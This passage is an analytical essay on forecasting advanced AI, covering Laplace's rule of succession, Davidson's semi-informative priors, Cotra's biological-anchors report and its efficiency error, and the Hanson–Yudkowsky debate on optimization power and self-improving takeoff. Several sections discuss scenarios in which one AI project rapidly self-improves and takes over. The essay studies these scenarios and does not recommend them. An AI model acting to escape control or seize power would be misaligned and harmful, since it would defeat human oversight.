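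Yudkowsky was right that no rule proposed so far picks a reference class for AI without a judgement about causes. But choosing a class usually takes much less causal knowledge than forecasting without one. Seymour Fox needed to know only that other curriculum-writing teams faced roughly the same difficulties as Kahneman's, not what those difficulties were or how many months each would add. Hanson and Yudkowsky needed to know more, because their comparisons depended on how easily rivals could copy an AI and how strongly its gains would feed back into further gains, and nobody had measured either.

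## Giving a probability to something that has never happened

Nobody has built an AI as capable as people in every field, so a forecaster who counts past cases gets a probability of zero, which taken literally means it can't happen. The French polymath Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the reverse problem. He asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Counting past cases gives 100%, even for someone who has seen only three sunrises.

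Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that at the start every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It follows that after *N* sunrises and no failures, the chance of another sunrise is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is his rule of succession. One gets the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise. After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

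### Sixty-four failures

Davidson (2021), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied this rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, not how fast it would improve afterwards. By AGI he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He treated each year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched AI as a field, as one attempt to build it, which gave 64 failures by 2020.

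The rule gives a 65/66 chance that the next year will also pass without AGI. The chance that all sixteen years up to 2036 pass without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each numerator after the first cancels with the denominator before it, leaving 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. In general, after *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* attempts is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

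The answer depends heavily on when the counting starts.

| Start | Reason for starting there | Failures by 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | The Industrial Revolution | 220 | 7% |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 75 | 17% |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth conference | 64 | 20% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 20 | 43% |

Changing the unit from years to months makes almost no difference to the forecast for 2036, since it multiplies past and future attempts alike. But it matters a lot for early forecasts. In 1956, the rule would have given a 99% chance of AGI within ten years if an attempt took a month, 91% if it took a year, and 83% if it took two years. All three are absurdly high, and Davidson traced the problem to the rule's assumption that the first attempt has a 50% chance of success.

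The unit can also be an amount of work instead of a length of time. If each year of work by one researcher is an attempt, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 71%. When *n* is large, the formula reduces to the share of all attempts up to 2036 that come after 2020. That share is high because the field had been growing so fast that most of the work would be done in those later years.

### Davidson's repairs

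Davidson kept the rule's structure but replaced the 50% with a "first-trial probability", the chance that the first attempt succeeds. He called the result a "semi-informative prior" because the forecaster uses some knowledge of how hard such projects tend to be but ignores everything about how AI works. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, the chance of success in the next *k* attempts after *n* failures is *k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. With *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

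He chose the first-trial probability using four reference classes.

| Reference class | What he inferred for one year of research | How informative he thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | At least 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society, of which he assumed there had been two | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
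| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or the same method would predict too many breakthroughs | Weakly |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170, from a count by AI Impacts | Least |

The conjectures provided the best data, but Davidson doubted that solving one was much like building AGI. The class he thought most relevant had eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. He also had to allow for the failures missing from his list. He chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and said that someone could reasonably differ from any of his figures by a factor of three or more.

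With such a low first-trial probability, the start date matters much less. At 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because 64 years without success would not surprise someone who expected the project to take centuries. Starting in 5000 BC would cut the chance to 0.2%, but that treats a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a year in a modern laboratory. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 attempts instead of nearly seven thousand, and the chance rose to about 3%.

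Davidson also had to decide how quickly failures should lower a forecaster's estimate. Under his preferred setting, which treats the initial estimate as if it rested on one imaginary success, someone who starts at 1/100 and sees a hundred failures would fall to 1/200. Using ten imaginary successes would represent great confidence in the initial estimate, and the same hundred failures would lower it only to 1/110. Davidson thought this estimate was too slow to change, given how little anyone knew about the difficulty.

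The unit of trial made more difference. Besides calendar years, Davidson considered two other kinds of attempt:

- **Research.** An attempt is a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research in general, so AI was making attempts faster than a typical field. The central estimate doubled to 8%.
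- **Computation.** An attempt is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop one AI system. Computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, which raised the central estimate to about 15%.

Davidson gave each of the three units an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built. After adjusting the weights for the failures so far, he arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He thought the 2036 figure could reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 18%.

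If a forecaster allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, starting out more optimistic about early success can lead to a lower forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives impossibility a 20% chance and otherwise thinks the first year of research has a 1/10 chance of success. On these assumptions, AGI would probably have arrived long before 2020 if it were possible, so the failures raise the probability that it is impossible to 67% and lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to 5.9%. A forecaster who also starts with 20% on impossibility but gives the first year a 1/100 chance ends up at 6.3%.

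Davidson's most useful result is that, in his model, decades of failure to build AGI can't by themselves push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. People often cite those failures as evidence that AGI is far away, but someone who puts the chance at 1% must have thought, before anybody tried, that the project would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### What the reviewers said

Several academics reviewed the work, among them Hanson and the philosopher Alan Hájek. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, such as ancient ambitions like immortality and turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the time it took to get from the first idea of a technology, such as flight, to a working version. One suggestion, dating AGI by when the world economy passes some size, is close to Hanson's own method. Davidson did not work out what first-trial probabilities these classes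 would give. Ancient ambitions would presumably give a very low probability, so the range from 1% to 18% reflects the classes he chose as well as his uncertainty within them.

In his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), Hanson contrasted mathematical papers that state every key assumption at the start with papers that make readers search for them. Hájek and his fellow reviewer Jeremy Strasser connected Davidson's choice of imaginary successes to the reference class problem. If AGI clearly belonged to one class of similarly difficult projects, a forecaster could be confident about its difficulty and should learn slowly from failure. Because AGI could belong to several classes that differ widely, the forecaster should learn faster.

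Another academic reviewer called it the most serious attempt at the question so far, but would not have bet money on the conclusions. The reviewer objected to using a single probability, because a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%, yet we should be far less confident about the second. The reviewer also suspected that ten clever people would think of factors that Davidson had missed.

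Davidson replied with an example of how this could change a decision. Suppose investing in AI safety has a value of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a value of 1 either way. Four of five equally weighted models imply that AGI is far away. Investing then has an average value of 0.6, so someone who maximises the average would not invest. But not investing could turn out 2 worse than investing, while investing could turn out at most 1 worse than not investing, so someone who minimises the worst regret would invest. Averaging the five models into one probability hides the choice between these two rules.

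By late 2026 no AI had clearly met Davidson's definition, so his forecast has neither succeeded nor failed. His central estimate falls from 8% to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and calendar years as attempts, the chance for the ten years from 2026 to 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. The forecast falls even though AI improved greatly between 2020 and 2026, because the only fact it uses about those years is that nobody built AGI. Davidson had described his method as a starting point for people with other evidence to adjust, and said it is less useful when people can measure progress toward the goal.

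### Estimating from the brain

The best-known attempt to measure progress came from his colleague Ajeya Cotra. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked her for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog of the writer Scott Alexander. She posted it online as a *Draft report on AI timelines*, and people usually call it "Bio Anchors". She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her argument had five steps:

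1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Biology supplies the guesses, or anchors. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for thirty years uses about 10²⁴ in total. The nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history used perhaps 10⁴¹. Other guesses, in between, start from an artificial network about as powerful as a brain and vary how far ahead it must learn to plan, from seconds to years.
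2. Spread 90% of the probability over these guesses, and keep 10% for the possibility that they are all far too low, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes in its summary.
3. Reduce the requirement each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI.
4. Forecast the largest amount of computation that anyone will buy for one system, from the falling price of computing and the growing willingness to pay.
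5. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that developers could meet by then.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) classes Cotra's method as an inside view and Davidson's as an outside view. The label fits Cotra's method because it relies on the causal claim that computation is the main thing holding AI back. But she filled in her causal model by extrapolating trends in prices, spending and efficiency, so others called her dates an outside view. Yudkowsky rejected her forecast, although it was a detailed attempt at what he had asked for in 2008, forecasts that reason from what produces progress.

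### The trick that never works

Yudkowsky replied in December 2021 with a long dialogue titled *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had estimated the brain's computing power and predicted that machines would match it around 2010. Yudkowsky objected to such estimates because an AI would not work the way a brain does, so it would use computation very differently. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He had given up his own early forecast of this kind for much the same reason.

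Yudkowsky also expected someone to find a better way of building AI long before people could afford to copy the brain's computation by brute force. Cotra allowed for steady gains in efficiency, but he thought new ideas would make her calculation irrelevant. He therefore expected AGI well before 2050, though he declined to give his own probability distribution. He also cited Platt's law, an old joke that forecasters always place human-level AI about thirty years away, which is almost exactly where Cotra's median fell.

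Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered later that month. He agreed that the anchors could not pinpoint a date, but he valued them for setting rough bounds. Once developers can afford as much computation as the larger anchors require, it is hard to argue that they still lack enough for AGI, and better ideas would only make it arrive sooner. On this reading Moravec's failure mattered less, because a bound does not imply that AGI will arrive as soon as computers match the brain.

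Karnofsky's defence was sound, but it left a median of 2050 unjustified. If a method mainly gives a date by which AI is likely to have arrived, every surprise of the kind Yudkowsky expected would move the date earlier. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to expect an earlier date but no way to tell how much earlier, so his argument would have supported 2030 and 2045 equally well. His argument about chips in 2008 had the same limitation.

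### What went wrong with the date

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate much of AI research might be enough. In 2023 Davidson published a version of her model in which AI could speed up its own development, and this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander thought Cotra had been right about most of the difficult things, including that AI would improve mainly through larger amounts of computation and that spending would grow enormously. To explain the forecast's late date, he used a 2025 review by John Crox, who had compared the forecasts with Epoch's newer data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor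 of about 10.7 a year, because the amount of computing grew by a factor of 3.6 and the efficiency of the algorithms by a factor of 3.

Suppose the requirement were 10¹² times what GPT-3 used, roughly the gap Alexander has in mind. At growth of 3.6 times a year, developers would reach it in about 22 years, in 2042, while at 10.7 times a year they would reach it in about 12 years, in 2032. Cotra's own date was later than both, because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades.

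Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Her main evidence was a study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that developers in 2019 needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, which implies that the requirement halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because, she reasoned, researchers had been able to work directly on the image benchmark but could not work directly on a transformative AI that nobody had yet trained.

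Cotra's adjustment was reasonable, but it made the forecast worse. Even the original 68% a year was far below the 200% that Epoch later measured at the frontier. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious gains. Matching a 2012 program was an easy task. Cotra had chosen the wrong nearby case, much as a forecaster can choose the wrong reference class. She had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model.

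The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model, despite its detail, depended mostly on Moore's law continuing, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the rate used in the model. He also thought the model gave overconfident results because it treated important quantities as single numbers instead of ranges. Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander considered typical in 2026.

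The biological guesses that drew so much criticism turned out to matter little. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and using only the most plausible guess, that the brain must plan over hours or days, barely changes the date. The guess that planning a few seconds ahead would suffice has already failed, since AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds. In May 2026, METR, which measures how long a task AI can handle, estimated in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

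When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the forecast date moved to 2030. Alexander, who put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, took this as a point in favour of the method. It is encouraging that one corrected number accounts for so much of the gap. But agreement with opinion in 2026 does not show that the forecast is right, because people formed their opinions while watching the same trends that Crox entered into the model. Only the arrival of AGI, or a long delay, could test the estimate of how much computation AGI needs.

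The outcome so far doesn't clearly favour either side of the 2021 exchange. Yudkowsky expected a date earlier than 2050, and most of the evidence since then points that way. But he expected a new way of building AI to be the reason, and as of 2026 Alexander saw none. Progress came from larger training runs and more efficient algorithms, which were already in Cotra's model.

### From arrival to takeoff

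Cotra's 2020 report and Davidson's 2021 report forecast when advanced AI will arrive. A forecaster could accept a date of 2030 from either method and still think, like Hanson, that thousands of firms would share the gains, or, like Yudkowsky, that one project would take over. Forecasting takeoff speed requires a further model of how AI changes the rate of research, which Davidson began to supply in 2023.

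The lesson about starting points does carry over. Davidson's formula can be applied to a sudden takeover by one AI, but with no attempts on record it returns the first-trial probability, so Hanson would still give his 1% and Yudkowsky his 10%. The formula changes these estimates only if earlier cases count as failed attempts. Suppose a hundred past teams that, like Engelbart's, used their own tools to improve those tools all count as failed attempts. Yudkowsky's estimate would then fall from 1/10 to 1/110 and Hanson's from 1/100 to 1/200, so the two would differ by less than a factor of two, instead of ten.

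Yudkowsky would reject the count because people still did the thinking in all those teams. Hanson could reply that every attempt differs from the earlier ones in some way. Davidson faced the same choice when he judged how much the years before 1956 resembled modern research and decided that they should barely count.

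## Whether "optimization power" can be trusted before it is tested

Yudkowsky used his own concept of optimization power to explain why it mattered that people still did the thinking in teams like Engelbart's. He had defined the concept on 27 October 2008 in the post *Measuring Optimization Power*, three weeks before Hanson published his odds.

### Counting in bits

To measure optimization power, one needs a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them by whatever standard the process at work tends to satisfy. For natural selection, the standard is how well an organism copies itself. If there are *N* possible outcomes, and *n* of them are at least as good as the one that occurred, then

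optimization power = log₂(*N*/*n*) bits.

Suppose a process could have produced any of eight outcomes and produced the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so its optimization power is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. The best outcome would have given 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, and a one-in-a-million result gives 19.9 bits. When some outcomes are likelier than others, the measure uses the probability of doing at least as well without optimization instead of that fraction.

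Yudkowsky pointed out that randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost never produce a vehicle, so a car represents a huge number of bits of optimization for someone who wants to travel. An eye or a wing does too, for an animal that needs to survive, so he could treat evolution and engineering as two cases of one activity. He defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many fields, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue could hit very small targets only in chess.

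The number of bits depends on what would have happened without the process, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of the idea, calls the default distribution. A commenter on the review observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the default chances are one half and one in a million, the same taco scores 1 bit in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. The commenter thought that finding the right default was essentially the whole problem. The measure also uses only the order of preference among outcomes, so the second best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly perfect or barely better than the worst. The review describes an attempt to fix this by including how much better each outcome is, but adding one terrible outcome that could never happen changes the resulting score.

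Other readers wanted the measure to include effort. One complained in 2008 that it left out the number of attempts. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted *Measuring Optimization Power* on LessWrong, a reader suggested counting bits per second, then pointed out that this would make a desk calculator a billion times more powerful if it ran a billion times faster. Hanson seems to have asked in 2008 how optimization power differed from wealth, which also helps people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate raw optimization power with intelligence.

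Yudkowsky admitted that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and he saw the formula as an ideal to approximate. He also described a good safeguard against seeing optimization everywhere, which is in effect a test for his own theory of history. Any sequence of thirty coin flips matches what some imaginable mind would want, so an observer has to use part of the evidence to infer the process's goal and power. The concept is useful only if it then predicts the rest of the evidence well enough to justify the added assumptions.

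### Graphs folded in on themselves

Yudkowsky had already sketched that theory in June 2008, in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted. He separated the meta level, the process that searches, from the object level, the things it finds. For most of the history of life, natural selection was the meta level and organisms were the object level. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation and reproduction that produced it, but cats do not redesign that cycle. A cat learns during its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to build what the other does.

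Humans were different because they could design almost anything and pass on what they learned. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, whereas evolution needs millions of years for a complex new design. But human inventions barely changed the brains that made them. Yudkowsky thought that a few innovations did reach the meta level, meaning they improved the process of design itself. His examples were sex for evolution and writing and science for people, and he thought progress sped up after each. He compared the rest of history, when that process barely changed, to someone jumping between islands without changing their legs.

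An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no such protected level. Yudkowsky described the result as taking the graph of optimization in and products out, and folding it in on itself. He illustrated this with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant one metre per second, the wheelbarrow goes ten metres in ten seconds. If its speed in metres per second instead equals its distance in metres from the starting line, a wheelbarrow that begins one metre past the line will be about 22 kilometres away after ten seconds.

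Yudkowsky expected the folded graph to be either nearly flat or explosive. An optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, is a flat case. It can speed up its own code, but the faster version finds no further improvements. Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb, also stopped improving. Above some threshold, he thought each improvement would make the next one easier to find. He thought growth was unlikely to proceed at a pace people could comfortably follow, because that would require returns in a very narrow range.

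Hanson answered on 4 December with an imaginary business plan. A firm studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them predict either very slow or very fast growth. It loses a million dollars in the slow cases and makes billions in the fast ones, so even a 0.1% chance of fast growth seems to justify the investment. But very few million-dollar investments return billions, however many models predict it. Hanson added that economists know many loops in which growth helps growth, such as larger populations producing more inventors and cheaper transport creating larger markets. Yudkowsky replied that companies like Microsoft and Google do exist, and that things that slow firms down, such as poor incentives and regulation, would not affect a single mind. Hanson said that finding models that predict explosive growth is little evidence that it will happen.

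### Checking the theory against the past

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's concepts were home-made and little used, but he had also tried to test them in June. He took the theory to predict that new kinds of optimizer would bring the largest increases in growth, improvements to the meta level the next largest, and all other innovations much smaller ones.

He compared this ranking with two records. The first was a list of five dramatic events in the fossil record:

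- the first cells, 3.8 billion years ago
- thread-like bacteria, 3.5 billion
- single-celled organisms with complex cells, 1.8 billion
- sexual reproduction, 1.1 billion
- animals, 0.6 billion

Hanson thought that perhaps two of the five were improvements to the meta level and that none was a new kind of optimizer. The appearance of human culture was much less noticeable than any of them. He conceded that the fossil record is poor and that nobody should expect a close match.

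The second record was the growth of the human economy. On Yudkowsky's theory, the arrival of humans should have mattered far more than farming or industry, but the three increases in growth were of similar size. Hanson also doubted the theory's explanations for farming and industry. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote didn't help farming much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, and he guessed that the cause was networks of specialists.

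Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into the post, and that he had not been thinking about farming when he wrote it. In retrospect, he thought farming mattered first because it supported a hundred times as many people, and then because its surpluses led to cities, specialists and writing. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a change to the meta level to cause a future speed-up if such changes had not caused the past ones.

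In November Yudkowsky answered that growth is a poor measure of optimization. For example, a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better will replace the old wolves, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the land will support about 9% fewer wolves. Evolution has found a better design while the population has shrunk. He preferred to measure how fast new adaptations replace old ones, and expected sexual reproduction to have increased that speed. He also guessed that the speed rises with the logarithm of population size, up to a limit, and noted that a laboratory experiment could test this.

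The wolf example is a good reason not to judge evolution by population counts, but those better measurements did not yet exist. Yudkowsky's categories were also loose. He called it a matter of taste whether the first cells counted as a change to the meta level. For DNA, he suggested counting anything that opened up so many new designs, and joked that "our abstractions are already breaking down". If a theory's author can decide afterwards which events were meta-level changes, the theory will fit almost any history.

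Hanson said he could not imagine how Yudkowsky could be confident in concepts that he couldn't connect to data. Yudkowsky answered that it depended on how hard a question he used them to answer, and that he wanted to answer only easy ones. One of his examples was whether there should be rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago. The other was whether the curves fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff. The second question was one of the main things he and Hanson disagreed about, and it depends on the size of the returns, so it is much harder than the first.

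### When several concepts fit the same data

Yudkowsky had asked which concepts, tested before people existed, could have been used to predict human intelligence, and Hanson had conceded that there might have been none. In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky raised a second problem with testing concepts on familiar cases. Several concepts may fit those cases equally well but lead to different predictions about the new one.

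Yudkowsky took his example from Hanson's field. Economists who study endogenous growth try to explain where productivity gains come from, instead of taking them as given. In one influential model, people create new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine *N* ideas three at a time, there are *N*!/(3!(*N* − 3)!) combinations. A hundred ideas give 161,700 and a thousand give about 166 million. As ideas accumulate, the combinations soon far outnumber those anyone can explore, so progress depends on the number of people exploring them.

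Yudkowsky pointed out that the forecast uses only the last step. Any theory with more ideas than people to exploit them would fit the same growth data, so the data do not confirm that ideas come from combinations of three. Nobody had observed ideas combining in an experiment, and he thought that anyone who tried to build an AI this way would quickly find out how little the theory explained. He also doubted that good ideas are so plentiful, and said his friends in venture capital would laugh at the suggestion. He conceded that he might be underestimating the economists and that the model might be fine for their purposes.

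Moore's law has the same problem. Yudkowsky gave three accounts of it that all fit the record up to 2008, but they imply different outcomes if researchers start to think a hundred times faster while budgets stay the same.

| What drives the improvement in chips | What happens when researchers speed up |
|---|---|
| The passage of time | Nothing changes |
| Growing investment in factories and research, with diminishing returns | Little changes until investment grows |
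| The amount of thinking that researchers do | Chips improve much faster |

Yudkowsky found the first account silly. He was probably right, but the historical record could not confirm it, because researchers had never thought a hundred times faster. He applied the same argument to his own case. He could have rested it on the sharp rise in ability from chimpanzees to humans, and it would have sounded like verified history, but other explanations would have fit that rise just as well.

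### What counts as vetted

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky concluded from this that growth economics was useless, or that his own concepts were just as good. He then challenged Yudkowsky's claim that natural selection had not met diminishing returns as it produced larger brains, which Yudkowsky treated as something history could confirm. Hanson asked whether this was an established finding or a new one, and suggested that a journal would want more analysis. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether anybody had studied it. He reasoned that a human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that it had not taken anything like a thousand times as much selection to produce. Hanson thought this argument was far from enough.

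Yudkowsky asked in return what would have happened to Moore's law if, from 1970 onward, computers had been able to run researchers as capable as people. He also asked which concepts Hanson would use to answer, and whether hundreds of researchers had vetted them. Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", which applied one of the simplest growth models to an economy with computer-based workers. He called it "an early and crude attempt".

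Yudkowsky found that the machine workers in Hanson's paper became cheaper but never faster than people, and that computers improved at a rate Hanson had assumed rather than derived from the model. No economist had tested a model of emulated workers, because no such workers existed. Yudkowsky therefore asked how many new assumptions one could add to a standard model before it no longer counted as vetted, and whether Hanson would accept a model of faster researchers that added no more assumptions than his own. He asked Hanson to state his criterion, because an unstated one could easily exclude only the models whose conclusions Hanson disliked.

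Hanson did not give a number, but explained that economists start with the simplest version, in which a single quantity of labour covers the number of workers and their hours, training and speed of thought. Yudkowsky objected that these are not interchangeable, since nine women can't have a baby in one month. With chips a hundred times faster, one could run a hundred times as many researchers, run the same number a hundred times faster, or choose any mixture. The best choice must be at least as good as running the same number faster, so he concluded that the effect must be at least as strong as speeding up time a hundredfold. This conclusion goes too far, because factories and experiments would still run at their old speed. But Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately from their number.

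Hanson did have a standard for whole fields, and growth economics met it because so many researchers had tried out its concepts. He said he asked only for vetting, which is less demanding than verification. But this standard is a guide to where to look for concepts, and it doesn't settle whether a new model built from them deserves trust. Familiar equations don't help much if the forecast depends on the model's one new assumption.

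Yudkowsky did not offer a rule either, and said that no simple one existed. But he asked Hanson how tightly the data constrained a concept and whether another reasonable concept would fit them equally well, and these questions come closer to a usable test. A forecaster can also ask whether the concepts that fit make the same predictions. If they do, it doesn't matter which one is right. By this test, the standard parts of Hanson's model hardly matter, since its result depends mostly on how well machines can replace human labour and how fast they get cheaper. The result of Yudkowsky's theory depends on how much an AI gains from improving itself, and the data from evolution, compilers and human science provided very little evidence about that.

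### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to turn this missing quantity into a research problem about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An agent uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which give it more thinking to invest. He wanted each side in the debate to write down its curve for these returns and say which past observations would rule out the alternatives.

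Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could stop safely because he understood uranium atoms. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understood thinking nearly as well, and said he meant the pile as a simple example, not as an argument from analogy.

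He then described three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle.** Returns are too small to sustain growth. If a million units of work yield a gain of 6 (the base-10 logarithm of a million), then investing the 6 as well yields only 6.000003.
- **Combustion.** Returns are slightly above 1, as in the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually as it does more of the world's work. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
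- **Explosion.** Returns are well above 1 and arrive quickly, because an AI can rewrite its code or acquire more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

The reactor example also explains why Yudkowsky expected a flat curve or an explosive one. If each improvement leads to *k* more, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which is 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. A *k* of 0.5 doubles the original gain and 0.9 multiplies it by ten, while with a *k* of 1 or more the total has no limit. But this assumes that *k* stays constant. If AI's *k* began at 1.2 and fell below 1 once the easy improvements ran out, AI would improve quickly for a while and then level off. The outcome would depend on how far AI got before levelling off, which can't be worked out from the starting value of *k* alone.

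The report is more careful about evidence than the 2008 posts. It discusses chess, where multiplying a program's computing power by a given factor seems to add a fixed number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Measured in Elo points, the returns to computing power seem to diminish severely. They diminish much less when measured in odds of winning, because a fixed gap in rating corresponds to fixed odds. If ten times the computing power adds 200 points, for example, it roughly triples the program's odds against a given opponent, so the odds grow as the square root of computing power. One has to decide which scale matters for a self-improving AI before the chess results can favour fizzle or explosion.

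Yudkowsky also stepped back from his original concept. He still defined intelligence as the ability to hit small targets efficiently, but he admitted that target size does not correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe. For this problem, he thought it might be wiser to use "intelligence" to mean whatever it is in brains that lets people play chess, price bonds and invent guns. This change is reasonable and partly concedes Hanson's point. A forecaster could now study returns without counting bits, and researchers have since tried to estimate those returns for AI research itself.

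### Ngo asks for predictions

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo made Hanson's complaint more specific in a discussion with Yudkowsky about expected utility theory. In that theory, an agent chooses by weighting how much it wants each outcome by how likely the outcome is. Like optimization power, the theory starts from a ranking of outcomes, and Yudkowsky relied on it to predict how advanced AI would behave. Ngo asked what successful predictions anyone had made with it. He argued that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and that predicting something new is almost the only reliable protection against this.

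Yudkowsky said such predictions were rare because the simple consequences of a deep theory are things everyone already knows. For example, evolutionary psychology implies that people will enjoy sex. A sceptic might dismiss this as common sense, although no other theory of the mind specifically implies it. Yudkowsky thought the sceptic had failed to imagine that people might have been very different, for instance creatures that wanted most of all to roll down hills.

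When Ngo pressed him, Yudkowsky said there are only two major examples of general optimizers, natural selection and humans. He argued that anyone who refuses to draw conclusions from them will still forecast AI, but with an unstated theory. Ngo replied that the lack of predictions mattered precisely because there were only two examples. Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, but he didn't have one, so he carried on with less confidence. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who should guess which way is north but shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map.

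The comparison makes sense, and forecasters often do well on political questions without any explicit theory. But they find out within months how well they did, and the lost walker at least learns whether the path leads out. Yudkowsky's example about sex shows that an old fact can support a theory if rival theories don't imply it. Ngo said he was worried about whether Yudkowsky had correctly derived his conclusions about AI, and the example doesn't show that he had.

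Ngo raised a further difficulty that testing a concept cannot remove, which is that a correct argument about recursive self-improvement leads to a correct forecast only if nothing else changes AI first. Yudkowsky agreed that this premise was necessary and said forecasters should learn to state it openly. He admitted that in 2008 he had concentrated on answering Hanson and on an interesting way for AI to become powerful, and had missed a more boring one, using far more computing power. He maintained that his argument about what happens after an AI becomes capable enough was still unrefuted.

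In another of their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the language model GPT-3. Yudkowsky said its success was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had worked on it, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. He did not think it was enough to show that a much larger model of the same kind would match a human. But if Amodei's prediction counts in favour of his views, the shortage of predictions from Yudkowsky's own theory should count against it to some degree.

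## Whether thinking about the distant future distorts forecasts of AI

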